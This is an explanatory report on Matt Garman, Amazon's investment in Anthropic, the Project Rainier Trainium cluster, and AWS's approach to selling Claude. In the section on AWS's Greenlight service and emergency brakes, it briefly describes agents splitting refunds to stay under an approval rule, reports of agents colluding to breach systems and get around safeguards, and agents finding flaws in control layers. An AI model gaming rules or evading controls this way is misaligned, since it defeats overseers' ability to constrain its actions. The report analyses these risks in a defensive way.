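# Matt Garman on the AWS–Anthropic partnership and Project Rainier

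## What have Amazon and Anthropic agreed, and what does Garman say Amazon gets from it?

Matt Garman is the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. He interned there in the summer of 2005, before AWS launched publicly, and returned in 2006 as its first product manager, according to Del Rey (2024), in *Matt Garman rose from intern to AWS CEO*. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* recounts his early work on EC2, the service through which customers rent servers. He later ran sales and marketing. He missed out on the top job in 2021, when Amazon brought back a former AWS executive, Adam Selipsky, but got it in June 2024.

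Anthropic, an AI company, makes a family of large language models called Claude. AWS supplies computing power for training these models and for inference, which means running them for users. Much of that computing runs on Trainium, Amazon's own line of AI chips. AWS also sells Claude to its customers through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and also builds its own models, called Nova, which compete with Claude.

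### The investment, from $4 billion to a possible $33 billion

The partnership began in September 2023, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* sets out the terms. AWS became Anthropic's "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads". Anthropic would use Amazon's chips alongside the hardware it already had, and the two companies would develop later generations together. Anthropic kept its existing governance, including the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board.

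Amazon added $4 billion in November 2024, and AWS became Anthropic's primary training partner, meaning the main supplier, though never the only one, of computing power for training Claude. This brought Amazon's total investment to $8 billion, the figure usually given until April 2026, when Amazon announced another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. The maximum is now $33 billion.

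Amazon has paid the money more slowly than the headlines suggest. Its quarterly filing for mid-2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), shows that Amazon paid the first $8 billion in stages between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025. By 30 June 2026 it had paid a total of $18 billion.

| Announced | Sum | Form | Position at 30 June 2026 |
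|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 and November 2024 | $8 billion | Convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) | All paid |
| April 2026 | $5 billion | Non-voting preferred shares, Series G | All paid |
| April 2026 | Up to $20 billion | Non-voting preferred shares, Series H, for the first $5 billion | $5 billion paid, $15 billion still available |

Amazon's announcement linked the later money to "certain commercial milestones" without describing them. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, is more specific. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that the remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found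 that the published contracts black out the capacity required for each step, along with several of the prices at which notes convert into shares.

### What the stake is worth, and what it controls

Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026, more than thirteen times what it had paid. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) breaks the total into $146.2 billion of convertible notes and $92.5 billion of non-voting preferred shares. Amazon originally lent $6.2 billion through the notes, which are now worth more because they can convert into shares that have since become far more expensive. They remain notes because full conversion would have taken Amazon's ownership above the 12 percent cap in its agreement, though Amazon can waive that cap.

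The valuation is somewhat uncertain. Anthropic records the same notes as a debt, and on the same day it valued them $15.7 billion lower than Amazon did. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' per-share figures imply that Amazon has a claim on about 3.5 billion shares, so at that price the position would be worth roughly $340 billion, more than either company's estimate. This is a paper value, and the ownership cap makes it harder for Amazon to convert the whole position into stock.

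Changes in Anthropic's valuation directly affect Amazon's reported profit. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's operating income rose 55 percent, but Amazon's net income fell 2.4 percent. Amazon said this was mainly because the same quarter a year earlier had included a $9.5 billion pretax gain on Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

Amazon's large stake in Anthropic carries almost no formal power. Anthropic's strategic partners hold Class N common stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*), and Amazon's preferred shares are non-voting too. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders will largely run the company through their own special share class until enough of them have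 left, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust takes over. Any influence Amazon has over Anthropic therefore comes mostly from supplying chips and data centres and from serving as a sales channel.

### What Anthropic pays Amazon

In the April 2026 agreement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, which is more than Amazon is investing in Anthropic. In return, Anthropic gets up to 5 gigawatts of capacity (measured by the electricity the machines can draw). The commitment covers the second, third and fourth generations of Trainium, and Anthropic has the right to buy later ones.

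According to the prospectus, Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110.0 billion for the period from May 2026 to April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". If its spending falls short of that minimum, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can leave the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity.

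Spread evenly, the minimum comes to $11 billion a year. That equals about 6 percent of AWS's sales, which were running at $184 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Amazon (2026). The full minimum equals almost a fifth of AWS's backlog of signed but undelivered orders, which was $578 billion according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of Amazon's October earnings call.

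Amazon's April announcement still called AWS Anthropic's "primary training and cloud provider", but the contract sizes alone don't show that AWS comes first. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google, $121.3 billion in the November version of the prospectus, is larger than its commitment to Amazon and runs for a shorter time, which works out at about $16.5 billion a year. Anthropic also expected its spending with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, to reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity there was in place, although either side can cancel those contracts during 2027. These figures don't disprove the "primary" label, because the Amazon and Google amounts are minimums that don't separate training from inference, and actual use may be well above them.

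Amazon earns a third stream of income from selling Claude. Anthropic contracts directly with customers who reach it through the big cloud platforms and pays each platform a fee. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, though that share includes Google and Microsoft as well as Amazon. Amazon is also a customer and uses Claude in its own products. When the old notes fall due, Amazon may choose to collect what Anthropic owes on them by deducting it from what Amazon owes Anthropic.

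### Garman's reasons

Garman gave his fullest explanation in December 2024, just after Amazon's second $4 billion investment in Anthropic. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, and asked what Amazon got for the money. His answer, lightly edited in Kantrowitz's *AWS CEO Q&A*, had two parts.

Garman's first reason was that Anthropic was "a good bet". He said it had a very good team and had made remarkable progress in the market, and that Amazon liked where it was innovating. This is an ordinary reason to invest, and it would have applied even to a company that wasn't an AWS customer.

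His second reason was specific to Amazon, which wanted Trainium to be a real alternative to the Nvidia chips that ran nearly all AI computing at the time. Garman said that earlier challengers to Nvidia had fallen short on software because their tools for running models on an unfamiliar chip were never as good as Nvidia's. Anthropic could help by training one of the world's leading models on very large groups of Trainium chips (the cluster the partners call Project Rainier), which would expose faults early and at full scale. AWS could then fix the software and apply the lessons to later chips. Garman mentioned generations as far ahead as Trainium6. In exchange, Anthropic would get a cheaper platform.

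Speaking to TIME a few days later, Garman summed this up as a "flywheel", a term Amazon often uses for a loop that strengthens itself. Amazon learns from watching Anthropic build on Trainium, AWS customers get the resulting models through Bedrock, and "we can grow the business together." Unlike his first account, this one includes the business that Claude brings to AWS.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic has so far done extraordinarily well as a bet, by both Amazon's own valuation and the market's. Garman's other reason, what Amazon learns from Anthropic, is harder to check. Amazon's April 2026 announcement describes almost daily contact between Anthropic's engineers and Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design arm, with data from Claude's training runs feeding into the design of new chips. That closely fits Garman's account, but Amazon has a commercial interest in promoting its chips.

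Better evidence would be other customers choosing Trainium because it had improved, and there are signs of this. On the October 2026 call, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that demand was strong enough for the company to plan on offering Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027. He also said that revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, had grown more than twentyfold in a year. Anthropic's own contract, signed in that same year and covering both chips, presumably accounts for a good part of that growth, which makes it weaker evidence of demand from other customers than it first appears.

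### Is Amazon paying for its own sales?

Critics say such deals are circular. An investor gives a young company cash, the company spends it on the investor's cloud, and the investor reports the spending as revenue. Fortune (2025) illustrated this with a proposed $10 billion investment by Amazon in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The money would leave Amazon's balance sheet and come back to AWS as $10 billion of "new" sales. To shareholders, this growth looks like demand, even though part of it is Amazon's own money.

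The economist Dean Baker (2026) applies the point to Anthropic in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*. He argues that a substantial part of what Anthropic spends on computing from Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, comes from those two companies. Some of the money comes directly, and the rest comes indirectly, because the backing of such large firms encouraged others to invest. Baker grants that there is nothing wrong with investing in a promising start-up that is also a customer.

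The objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner, so investors' money must have covered much of the bill, and Amazon was one of the largest investors. A year later, those costs had fallen to 55 percent of revenue. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so most of the investors' money was unspent. Amazon's $18 billion was about an eighth of the total raised, and even the full $33 billion would cover only 30 percent of what Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS.

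Two features of the deal keep the worry alive. First, the prospectus ties the last $15 billion of Amazon's investment to computing capacity under the companies' commercial agreements, although Amazon's April announcement introduced the investment with the word "separately", as if it were unrelated to the $100 billion cloud contract. Second, if Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose value just as Anthropic had trouble paying for data centres Amazon had already built. A requirement to pay regardless of use protects Amazon only if Anthropic can pay.

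Garman does not appear to have directly answered the circular-money objection. When he defended Amazon's investments at the HumanX conference in April 2026, he was responding to a question about conflicts of interest between Anthropic and OpenAI, as Shopifreaks' *AWS CEO says investing billions in both Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported. Jassy came a little closer that month when he said of the new contract that Anthropic's ten-year commitment to Trainium "reflects the progress we've made together on custom silicon". In effect, he was claiming that Anthropic buys from AWS because the chips are good, and Garman's second reason implies the same thing. If true, this would be a fair reply to the critics. Whether it is true depends on how well Trainium performs for Anthropic, and Project Rainier is the place to look for evidence of that.

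## What is Project Rainier, and do Garman's claims about it hold up?

Project Rainier is the computing cluster that AWS built for Anthropic to train and run Claude on Trainium2 chips. AWS announced it at re:Invent in December 2024, and it was in use by 29 October 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025). Garman's claims about its size hold up well, but his claims about its speed and cost are harder to check, partly because he tends to give a multiple or a percentage without saying exactly what he is comparing.

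### How half a million chips work together

Sherwood News reported that Amazon planned to use more Trainium2 chips because each is less powerful than Nvidia's Blackwell, the market leader in 2025. According to Amazon, each server holds 16 chips, and four servers form an UltraServer, whose 64 chips exchange data over fast direct connections called NeuronLinks. A separate network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter, connects UltraServers within and between data centres. Amazon writes that Rainier joins "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, which looks like an exaggeration, since half a million chips fill only about 7,800.

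The connections matter because no single chip can hold a large model in its memory. Engineers divide the model among many chips and run many copies of it in parallel, each on different text. After every step, the copies pool their corrections so that all begin the next step with the same model. Chips that finish early wait for the slowest exchange. As a cluster grows, it can spend more of its time moving data, and beyond some point extra chips add little. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside an UltraServer, where the links are fastest. Distance makes the problem worse, and Amazon's description does not make clear whether Anthropic has ever run a single training job across several campuses.

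The other difficulty is that some chips will always be failing in a cluster this large, and one failed chip can hold up all the others that depend on its results. Annapurna Labs monitors the chips for early signs of trouble. According to Fortune (2025), the lab's system automatically shuts down a suspect chip and starts another in its place.

### The Indiana campus

Rainier's main site covers 1,200 acres of former farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana. Construction began in September 2024, and the plan is for 30 buildings drawing 2.2 gigawatts, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Amazon says it cools the buildings with outside air and needs no cooling water from October to March.

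The best outside evidence on the site's growth is *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines satellite images, regulatory filings and press reports. Epoch AI expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

| Date | Buildings running | Power for computing equipment | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
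| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 megawatts | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 megawatts | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 megawatts | 686,000 |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 |
| March 2028 (projected) | 1–32 | 1,925 megawatts | 1,746,000 |

These dates are approximate. Epoch AI infers them largely from how finished the roofs, generators and cooling equipment look from above, and from how long earlier buildings took.

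### Were there 500,000 chips in Indiana?

Garman told CNBC in an interview at Amazon's Seattle headquarters that Anthropic was already running about 500,000 chips in Indiana. CNBC published its report on 29 October 2025, though Epoch AI dates the remark to 17 October. Amazon's own account seems to conflict with this, since it describes "nearly half a million" chips spread across multiple data centres in the United States. Data Centre Magazine (2025) explicitly wrote that the project was not concentrated in a single location, though the same page quotes Garman placing the chips in Indiana.

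The evidence favours Garman. SiliconANGLE (2025), drawing on CNBC, put nearly 500,000 chips in the seven Indiana buildings then open, and Epoch AI found that this number fits the buildings. Epoch AI's estimate isn't fully independent, because it uses Garman's remark as confirmation. Garman gave a consistent account in an interview with theCUBE (2025) around re:Invent that December, describing 500,000 chips "all in basically a same data center campus". The most likely explanation is that Amazon counts each building as a data centre and uses the name Rainier for a project that extends beyond Indiana, although the half million chips were in that state.

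In the CNBC interview, Garman added, "it's going so well that they've actually doubled down on that order". The doubling did happen. Amazon expected Claude to use more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 that it was using over a million to train and serve Claude. They were probably not all in Indiana at first, although SiliconANGLE reported that the campus would pass a million by the end of the year. If 500,000 chips equal 300,000 H100s, Epoch AI's figures imply that the campus had about 785,000 chips in December 2025 and 1.1 million the following March.

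It is unclear whether Anthropic ordered more because the project was going well. Satisfaction with the chips may have played a part, but Anthropic was also short of computing power. Anthropic said in its April announcement that growth in consumer use had hurt Claude's reliability at busy times. With that shortage, it might well have ordered more of any workable chip.

Garman told CRN in December 2025 that over 500,000 Trainium2 chips were helping to build the next generations of Claude (*AWS Trainium3 AI Is ‘The Best Inference Platform In The World’*, 2025). The number is sound, but his statement could suggest that the whole cluster was training new models. Amazon says Anthropic uses Rainier both to build Claude and to deploy it, and neither company appears to have published how much of the cluster goes to each.

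### Five times the exaflops

Garman made his best-known claim about Rainier's computing power in the December 2024 interview with Kantrowitz, before the cluster existed. He said it would have five times the exaflops Anthropic had used to train its then-current models. An exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second.

Epoch AI's estimates for the first seven buildings imply a peak speed of about 1.2 petaflops per chip at 8-bit precision, or roughly 600 exaflops for 500,000 chips (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). If Rainier was five times as fast as what came before, Anthropic must have trained its earlier models on about 120 exaflops, the equivalent of 60,000 H100s. Anthropic does not appear to have published the real figure, so the claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

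Amazon later put the gain at "more than five times" the computing power behind Anthropic's previous models. This supports Garman's claim less than it seems to, because Anthropic had released newer models by then and "previous" may refer to different models from the ones Garman meant.

Peak speed also overstates the useful work a cluster does. It is the speed the cluster would reach if every part of every chip were calculating all the time, but in practice chips wait for data from memory, for other chips and for repairs. Training also often uses 16-bit numbers for at least some of the work, and chips typically process these at about half the 8-bit rate. For illustration, at 40 percent of its peak, Rainier would deliver 240 exaflops rather than 600.

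This also affects Garman's comparison, because five times the peak speed means five times the useful work only if the old and new clusters reach the same share of their peak. A new kind of chip might reach a lower share at first, partly because of its software, which Garman saw as the weak point of earlier challengers to Nvidia. Even a true fivefold gain in speed wouldn't determine how much computation went into the next Claude, which also depends on how long Anthropic trained it and on how many of the chips.

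### Is Trainium2 30 to 40 percent cheaper?

In the same interview, Garman used the range "30 to 40%" for two different things. When introducing Trainium2, he said it gave 30 to 40 percent "price performance gains" over the GPU-based servers AWS was renting out at the time. (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia makes.) Later, when discussing the cost of inference, he said Trainium2 would be 30 to 40 percent cheaper than the leading GPU platforms.

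These are different claims. Price-performance is computing work per dollar. A 30 percent gain means each dollar buys 1.3 times as much work, so the cost of a fixed job falls by only 23 percent. The table shows what each claim means for a job that would cost $100 million on GPUs.

| Claim | Calculation | Cost on Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% better price-performance | $100 million divided by 1.3 or 1.4 | $71–77 million |
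| 30–40% cheaper | $100 million times 0.7 or 0.6 | $60–70 million |

Trainium2 would need 43 to 67 percent better price-performance to make the job 30 to 40 percent cheaper. Both statements could still be true, since one was about AWS's GPU servers in general and the other about inference on the leading platforms. More likely, Garman was using one familiar figure loosely for both. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Web Services CEO Matt Garman bets on an agentic future* (2025) gave the same range as the typical saving from Graviton.

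The comparison would also soon be out of date. Garman told Kantrowitz he expected a Blackwell chip to deliver about 2.5 times the computing performance of an H100. If Trainium2's advantage was over H100 servers, Blackwell would match it as long as renting a Blackwell chip cost no more than about 1.8 or 1.9 times as much as renting an H100.

Outside analysts have found strengths in Amazon's chips, though on narrower measures. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) rated Trainium2 best on cost per unit of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal when a model is producing text. The evidence for Trainium3, the chip's successor, is stronger. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that it beat Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system, on performance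 per dollar in inference tests.

This result partly supports Garman's December 2025 prediction to CRN that Trainium3 would be the best inference platform in the world. It does not test training costs, and Nvidia has since released newer chips, called Vera Rubin. In his keynote on 1 December 2026, Garman introduced servers with these chips and said they were two and a half times better at inference than the GB300 generation, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. He also said that AWS would add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years.

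### Which chips train Claude?

In April 2026, Smith, in *AWS CEO*, quoted Garman making a much broader claim, that "all of Anthropic's latest models are trained on Trainium". The article is a poor source because it is labelled as AI-generated, attributes the remark to an unnamed public appearance reported on social media, and treats Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, both released in 2024, as recent. Without a recording or transcript, even the wording is uncertain.

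If Garman did say it, "trained on Trainium" could mean partly or entirely trained. The weaker reading, that Trainium does some of the training for every recent Claude model, fits Anthropic's statement that it uses more than a million of the chips to train and serve Claude. Smith took the stronger reading and headed the article's main text with the words "Fully Trained", though the quotation doesn't require that reading.

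Anthropic's description of its computing makes the stronger meaning unlikely. The company calls AWS only its "primary" training provider, and in April 2026 it said it spread its workloads "across a range of chips". In October 2025, Constellation Research reported that Anthropic was also buying Google's AI chips (TPUs) and that its models would run on Nvidia, AWS and Google hardware. Running a model on a chip isn't the same as training on it, so this doesn't prove that Google or Nvidia chips trained any particular Claude model. Anthropic also plans its own data centres outside AWS. In November 2025, it announced a $50 billion programme, starting with sites in Texas and New York, to support "research and development at the frontier" (Anthropic, 2025).

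### The cluster at the end of 2026

In April 2026, Amazon was still describing Rainier as having nearly half a million chips, though Anthropic was already using twice that number. The figure now also understates the Indiana campus, which Epoch AI estimates had 2.7 times as much capacity by October 2026 as when Garman spoke to CNBC.

Some of the newest Indiana buildings may contain Trainium3. Epoch AI describes the campus as using Trainium2, but it assigns buildings 17 and 18 nearly 40 percent more computing capacity per megawatt than the earlier ones, and about as much as it projects for later buildings with Trainium3. That improvement is far smaller than the "4X compute boost" over Trainium2 that Garman described to CRN. He didn't say whether he was comparing single chips or whole UltraServers, and neither comparison would show how much more computing Anthropic gets per megawatt.

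Electricity is now the usual measure of the partnership's size. The April 2026 agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity due by the end of the year. The Indiana campus can provide only part of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates its growth between March and October 2026 at just 127 megawatts, and even the finished site would draw 2.2 gigawatts, less than half the agreed maximum.

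Amazon has other places to put the rest. It has announced a separate $15 billion plan for 2.4 gigawatts elsewhere in northern Indiana, and *Amazon's Constellation of Compute* lists further sites in Mississippi and possibly North Carolina and Pennsylvania. It is unclear how much of this capacity will go to Anthropic.

Garman said in his December 2026 keynote that Trainium4 will start reaching AWS's data centres in the second half of 2027. Up to 1,152 of the new chips can work as one closely linked group, compared with 64 in a Trainium2 UltraServer, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). This should ease the communication problem that limits large training runs.

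Garman's figures for Trainium4 need the same care as his earlier ones. In the 2025 interview with theCUBE, he promised about eight times the computing power of Trainium3, when Amazon's stated target, according to 凤凰网, was six. The figure is now ten times, for calculations with 4-bit numbers, and Garman also says the chip will be twice as power-efficient. If these two figures described the same work, a Trainium4 would draw five times as much power as a Trainium3, so they probably measure different things. Garman no longer runs Annapurna Labs, the unit that designs these chips. Xie and colleagues point out that Amazon moved it in December 2025 into a separate organisation that reports to Jassy.

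## Does Garman sell Claude on Anthropic's reputation for safety?

Garman does not appear to sell Claude on Anthropic's reputation for safety. He praises Claude for what it can do and Anthropic for the quality of its people. When he talks about safety, he talks about the controls AWS puts around a model. He is not known to have cited Anthropic's safety record as a reason to buy Claude, though he speaks at many customer events and may have done so at one.

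### How AWS sells Claude

By April 2026, more than 100,000 customers were using Claude through Bedrock. AWS runs the model and answers requests from the customer's software, and the customer can apply the same access rules and logs it uses for its other AWS services. The customer can also switch to another company's model, now including OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Claude on AWS* lists two other ways to use Claude through AWS. Claude Platform on AWS offers Anthropic's full set of tools, with AWS handling sign-in and billing, and Claude Enterprise is a package for office staff.

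Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) describes a further option, available to some customers since December 2026. AWS installs and runs computing equipment in the customer's data centre, where Claude processes requests, and the customer provides the space and electricity. Amazon aims this at governments, regulated industries and countries whose laws restrict where data may go, and it names Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, Brazil's oil company, among those interested. Amazon promises that Anthropic cannot see what these customers write and that neither company will train models on it.

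Amazon is mainly selling security here, meaning control over who can reach the customer's data. Safety, in the sense Anthropic is known for, concerns what the model might do or help somebody else do, so a very secure model can still give dangerous advice.

Anthropic does use safety to sell Claude on AWS. The first selling point on its page is "Safety built in", and it called its 2023 announcement of the partnership *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*. The customers quoted on the page praise things such as reliability, early access to new features and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One credits Claude with cutting production costs by 80 percent, but none mentions safety. Companies choose such quotations, so they are weak evidence of why people buy, though Anthropic could have chosen one about safety.

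### What Garman praises

Garman's interview with TIME offers the clearest evidence, because it covered Anthropic and safety one after the other. Asked how Anthropic fitted into AWS's strategy, he said it had "one of the strongest AI teams in the world" and the leading model. He said most people considered Claude Sonnet the best model for reasoning and coding, and that customers spoke well of it.

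When the interviewer then asked how he was thinking about safety, Garman didn't bring up Anthropic again. He said customers were excited about "models from us" partly because "we care a ton about safety", then described the controls AWS offers. "Models from us" most naturally means Nova, which Amazon had just launched. It could also mean every model on Bedrock, but even then Garman was crediting AWS.

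He gave Kantrowitz the same kind of reasons that month for backing Anthropic. Two years later, he introduced Claude for customers' own data centres in a keynote about trust, cost and security, according to Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*.

A plausible commercial reason for this is that Bedrock's selling point is its choice of models. If Garman told customers to pick Claude because it was the safe one, he would cast doubt on the others, including Amazon's own. Controls that work with any model don't create that problem.

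### Safety as something AWS adds

Garman told TIME that safety needs "belt and suspenders". The developer builds controls into the model, and the customer then adds guardrails, which limit what the model may say or do in a particular application. He said the second layer is needed because "unsafe" means different things in different businesses. An insurance company doesn't want its app giving medical advice, but a healthcare company may want its app to do so.

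He also described automated reasoning checks, which AWS had just launched. These test a model's answer against information the customer has supplied and, for some answers, can prove mathematically that the two are consistent. A "proved" answer can still be wrong if the customer's documents are wrong, and Garman claimed only to eliminate made-up statements "for a subset of answers".

In December 2026, AWS extended the idea from answers to actions with Greenlight, a service for agents. Agents are AI systems that take many steps on their own to complete a task, such as looking up an order and then issuing a refund. Garman said in his keynote that a lack of trust kept customers from putting agents to work (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*).

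To support this, he said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1 percent of its steps has only about a 35 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. The exact figure is 37 percent (0.999^1000). The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the whole job. But agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, and one that fixed nine out of ten would have about a 90 percent chance of success. Garman's general point still holds, since a 10 percent failure rate is far too high for moving money.

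Greenlight first drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and business data, and infers others from how the company's agents have behaved before. Staff can also write rules in ordinary language. The service then translates the rules into mathematical logic and checks the agent's actions against them. Logic can cover every possible case, including those nobody thought to test.

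Suppose a shop has a rule that an agent needs a manager's approval to issue a refund above $200. Greenlight should stop an unapproved $500 refund every time, however persuasive the customer is. But an agent that issued three $150 refunds on the same order would follow the rule while defeating its purpose. The proof applies to the rule as written, so somebody still has to notice what the rule omits. Rules inferred from past behaviour may also turn old mistakes into policy.

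Garman pointed out that AWS has used automated reasoning for more than a decade, for example to check whether any combination of settings leaves a customer's stored files open to the internet. That record is real, but the problem is easier because access settings already have exact meanings, which a company's refund policy usually lacks. Greenlight is still in preview, according to Faisal, so there is little evidence yet of how well it handles the harder problem. Mzekandaba lists Delta Air Lines, Salesforce and PwC among the companies looking to use it.

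Greenlight is not tied to Claude, since developers can also add it to OpenAI's rival tool Codex or Amazon's own Kiro, as well as to Claude Code. It also serves AWS's wider business. Garman calls agents "the super users of the cloud today" (Furrier, 2026, *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*). An agent can run thousands of database queries at once where a human analyst would run a few, so customers who come to trust agents are likely to buy more computing from AWS.

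### Emergency brakes and the pace of development

Garman explained the thinking behind this in a blog post on 23 November 2026, a week before the keynote. *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (Bensinger, 2026) reports his view that trust comes from engineering systems so that outcomes stay under control "regardless of what's running inside them", and "isn't built by making promises about our intentions". He compared a shutdown switch to a car's emergency brake, which is a last resort, while the ordinary brakes and steering keep the driver safe.

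This is close to the opposite of selling Claude on Anthropic's reputation. If the controls work regardless of what is running inside them, it shouldn't matter much to a customer whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

His practical advice was fairly conventional. He said that an agent should have no more permissions than the person operating it, and often far fewer, and that developers should stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously. He also warned that "hype" about AI safety could distract leaders from building better software. *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) interpreted the post as an attempt to play down fears about AI and reported that Garman urged companies to be bold in deploying it.

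One passage fits that reading less well. In Bensinger's paraphrase, Garman said "that might include halting production of new models", even though others release theirs without proper testing. Here "that" probably refers to building software responsibly. If so, Garman accepts that a careful company may sometimes have to stop, but he was talking about a company's own decision, not a general slowdown.

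Garman's argument is weakest where it assumes that the controls are stronger than the agents they contain. Bensinger mentions reports from earlier in 2026 of groups of agents working together to breach computer systems and get around built-in safeguards. A control layer is also software, so an agent that is good at finding software flaws may find some in it. Garman's call for stress-testing suggests he knows this, but the possibility of such flaws makes the last resort more important than his comparison implies.

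Amazon as a company had already called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), and it wanted AI labs to release models only once they were safe. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Calls for AI Safeguards Without a Slowdown. Can AWS Benefit?* (2026) interprets Amazon's position as not asking anyone to slow down.

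In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which asks for a slowdown. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. He and Garman also differ on jobs. Amodei has warned of heavy job losses among entry-level office workers, while Garman told Platformer that junior employees are as necessary as ever.

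Amazon and Amodei largely agree on testing before release. They disagree about whether testing is enough and whether governments should be able to control the speed of development. Garman's argument doesn't really address Amodei's concern. Permissions and guardrails, such as an AWS customer's refund rules, govern what an agent does once the customer deploys it, but Amodei is worried about what happens earlier, inside the laboratory, when a company trains a much more capable model and then uses it to make another. AWS also has a commercial reason to prefer Garman's approach, because a slower pace would probably reduce demand for the computing it sells.

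### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's reputation for safety was tested in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that AI companies with defence contracts allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic wanted written exceptions for the surveillance of American citizens and for autonomous weapons. Defence officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because the law already forbade those uses, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon later did so, which bars contractors from using Claude in their military work.

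Amazon had a good deal to lose because it had invested in Anthropic and sold Claude to many of the affected companies. Jassy met Hegseth around this time. When Anthropic came up, Jassy declined to take its side, according to two people briefed on the meeting. Amazon and Anthropic declined to comment to Albergotti.

Jassy's silence is hard to interpret. One Anthropic investor said that Anthropic had asked its backers to say nothing, and another feared that speaking up would make matters worse. Jassy could have stayed silent for either reason without disagreeing with Anthropic's principles. Amazon also does a lot of business with the government, which Garman had told TIME was one of AWS's most important customers.

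AWS kept selling Claude for work unrelated to defence, which preserved most of the business. This was limited support, because the designation allowed those sales. The dispute may even have helped Anthropic with the public. Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store that weekend.

The courts have split because the government issued two designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*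 (2026).

The appeals court's reasoning is awkward for anyone selling Claude on safety. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic sees keeping some say over how its models behave as part of making them safe, but a defence customer may see it as a way for a supplier to interfere with its equipment.

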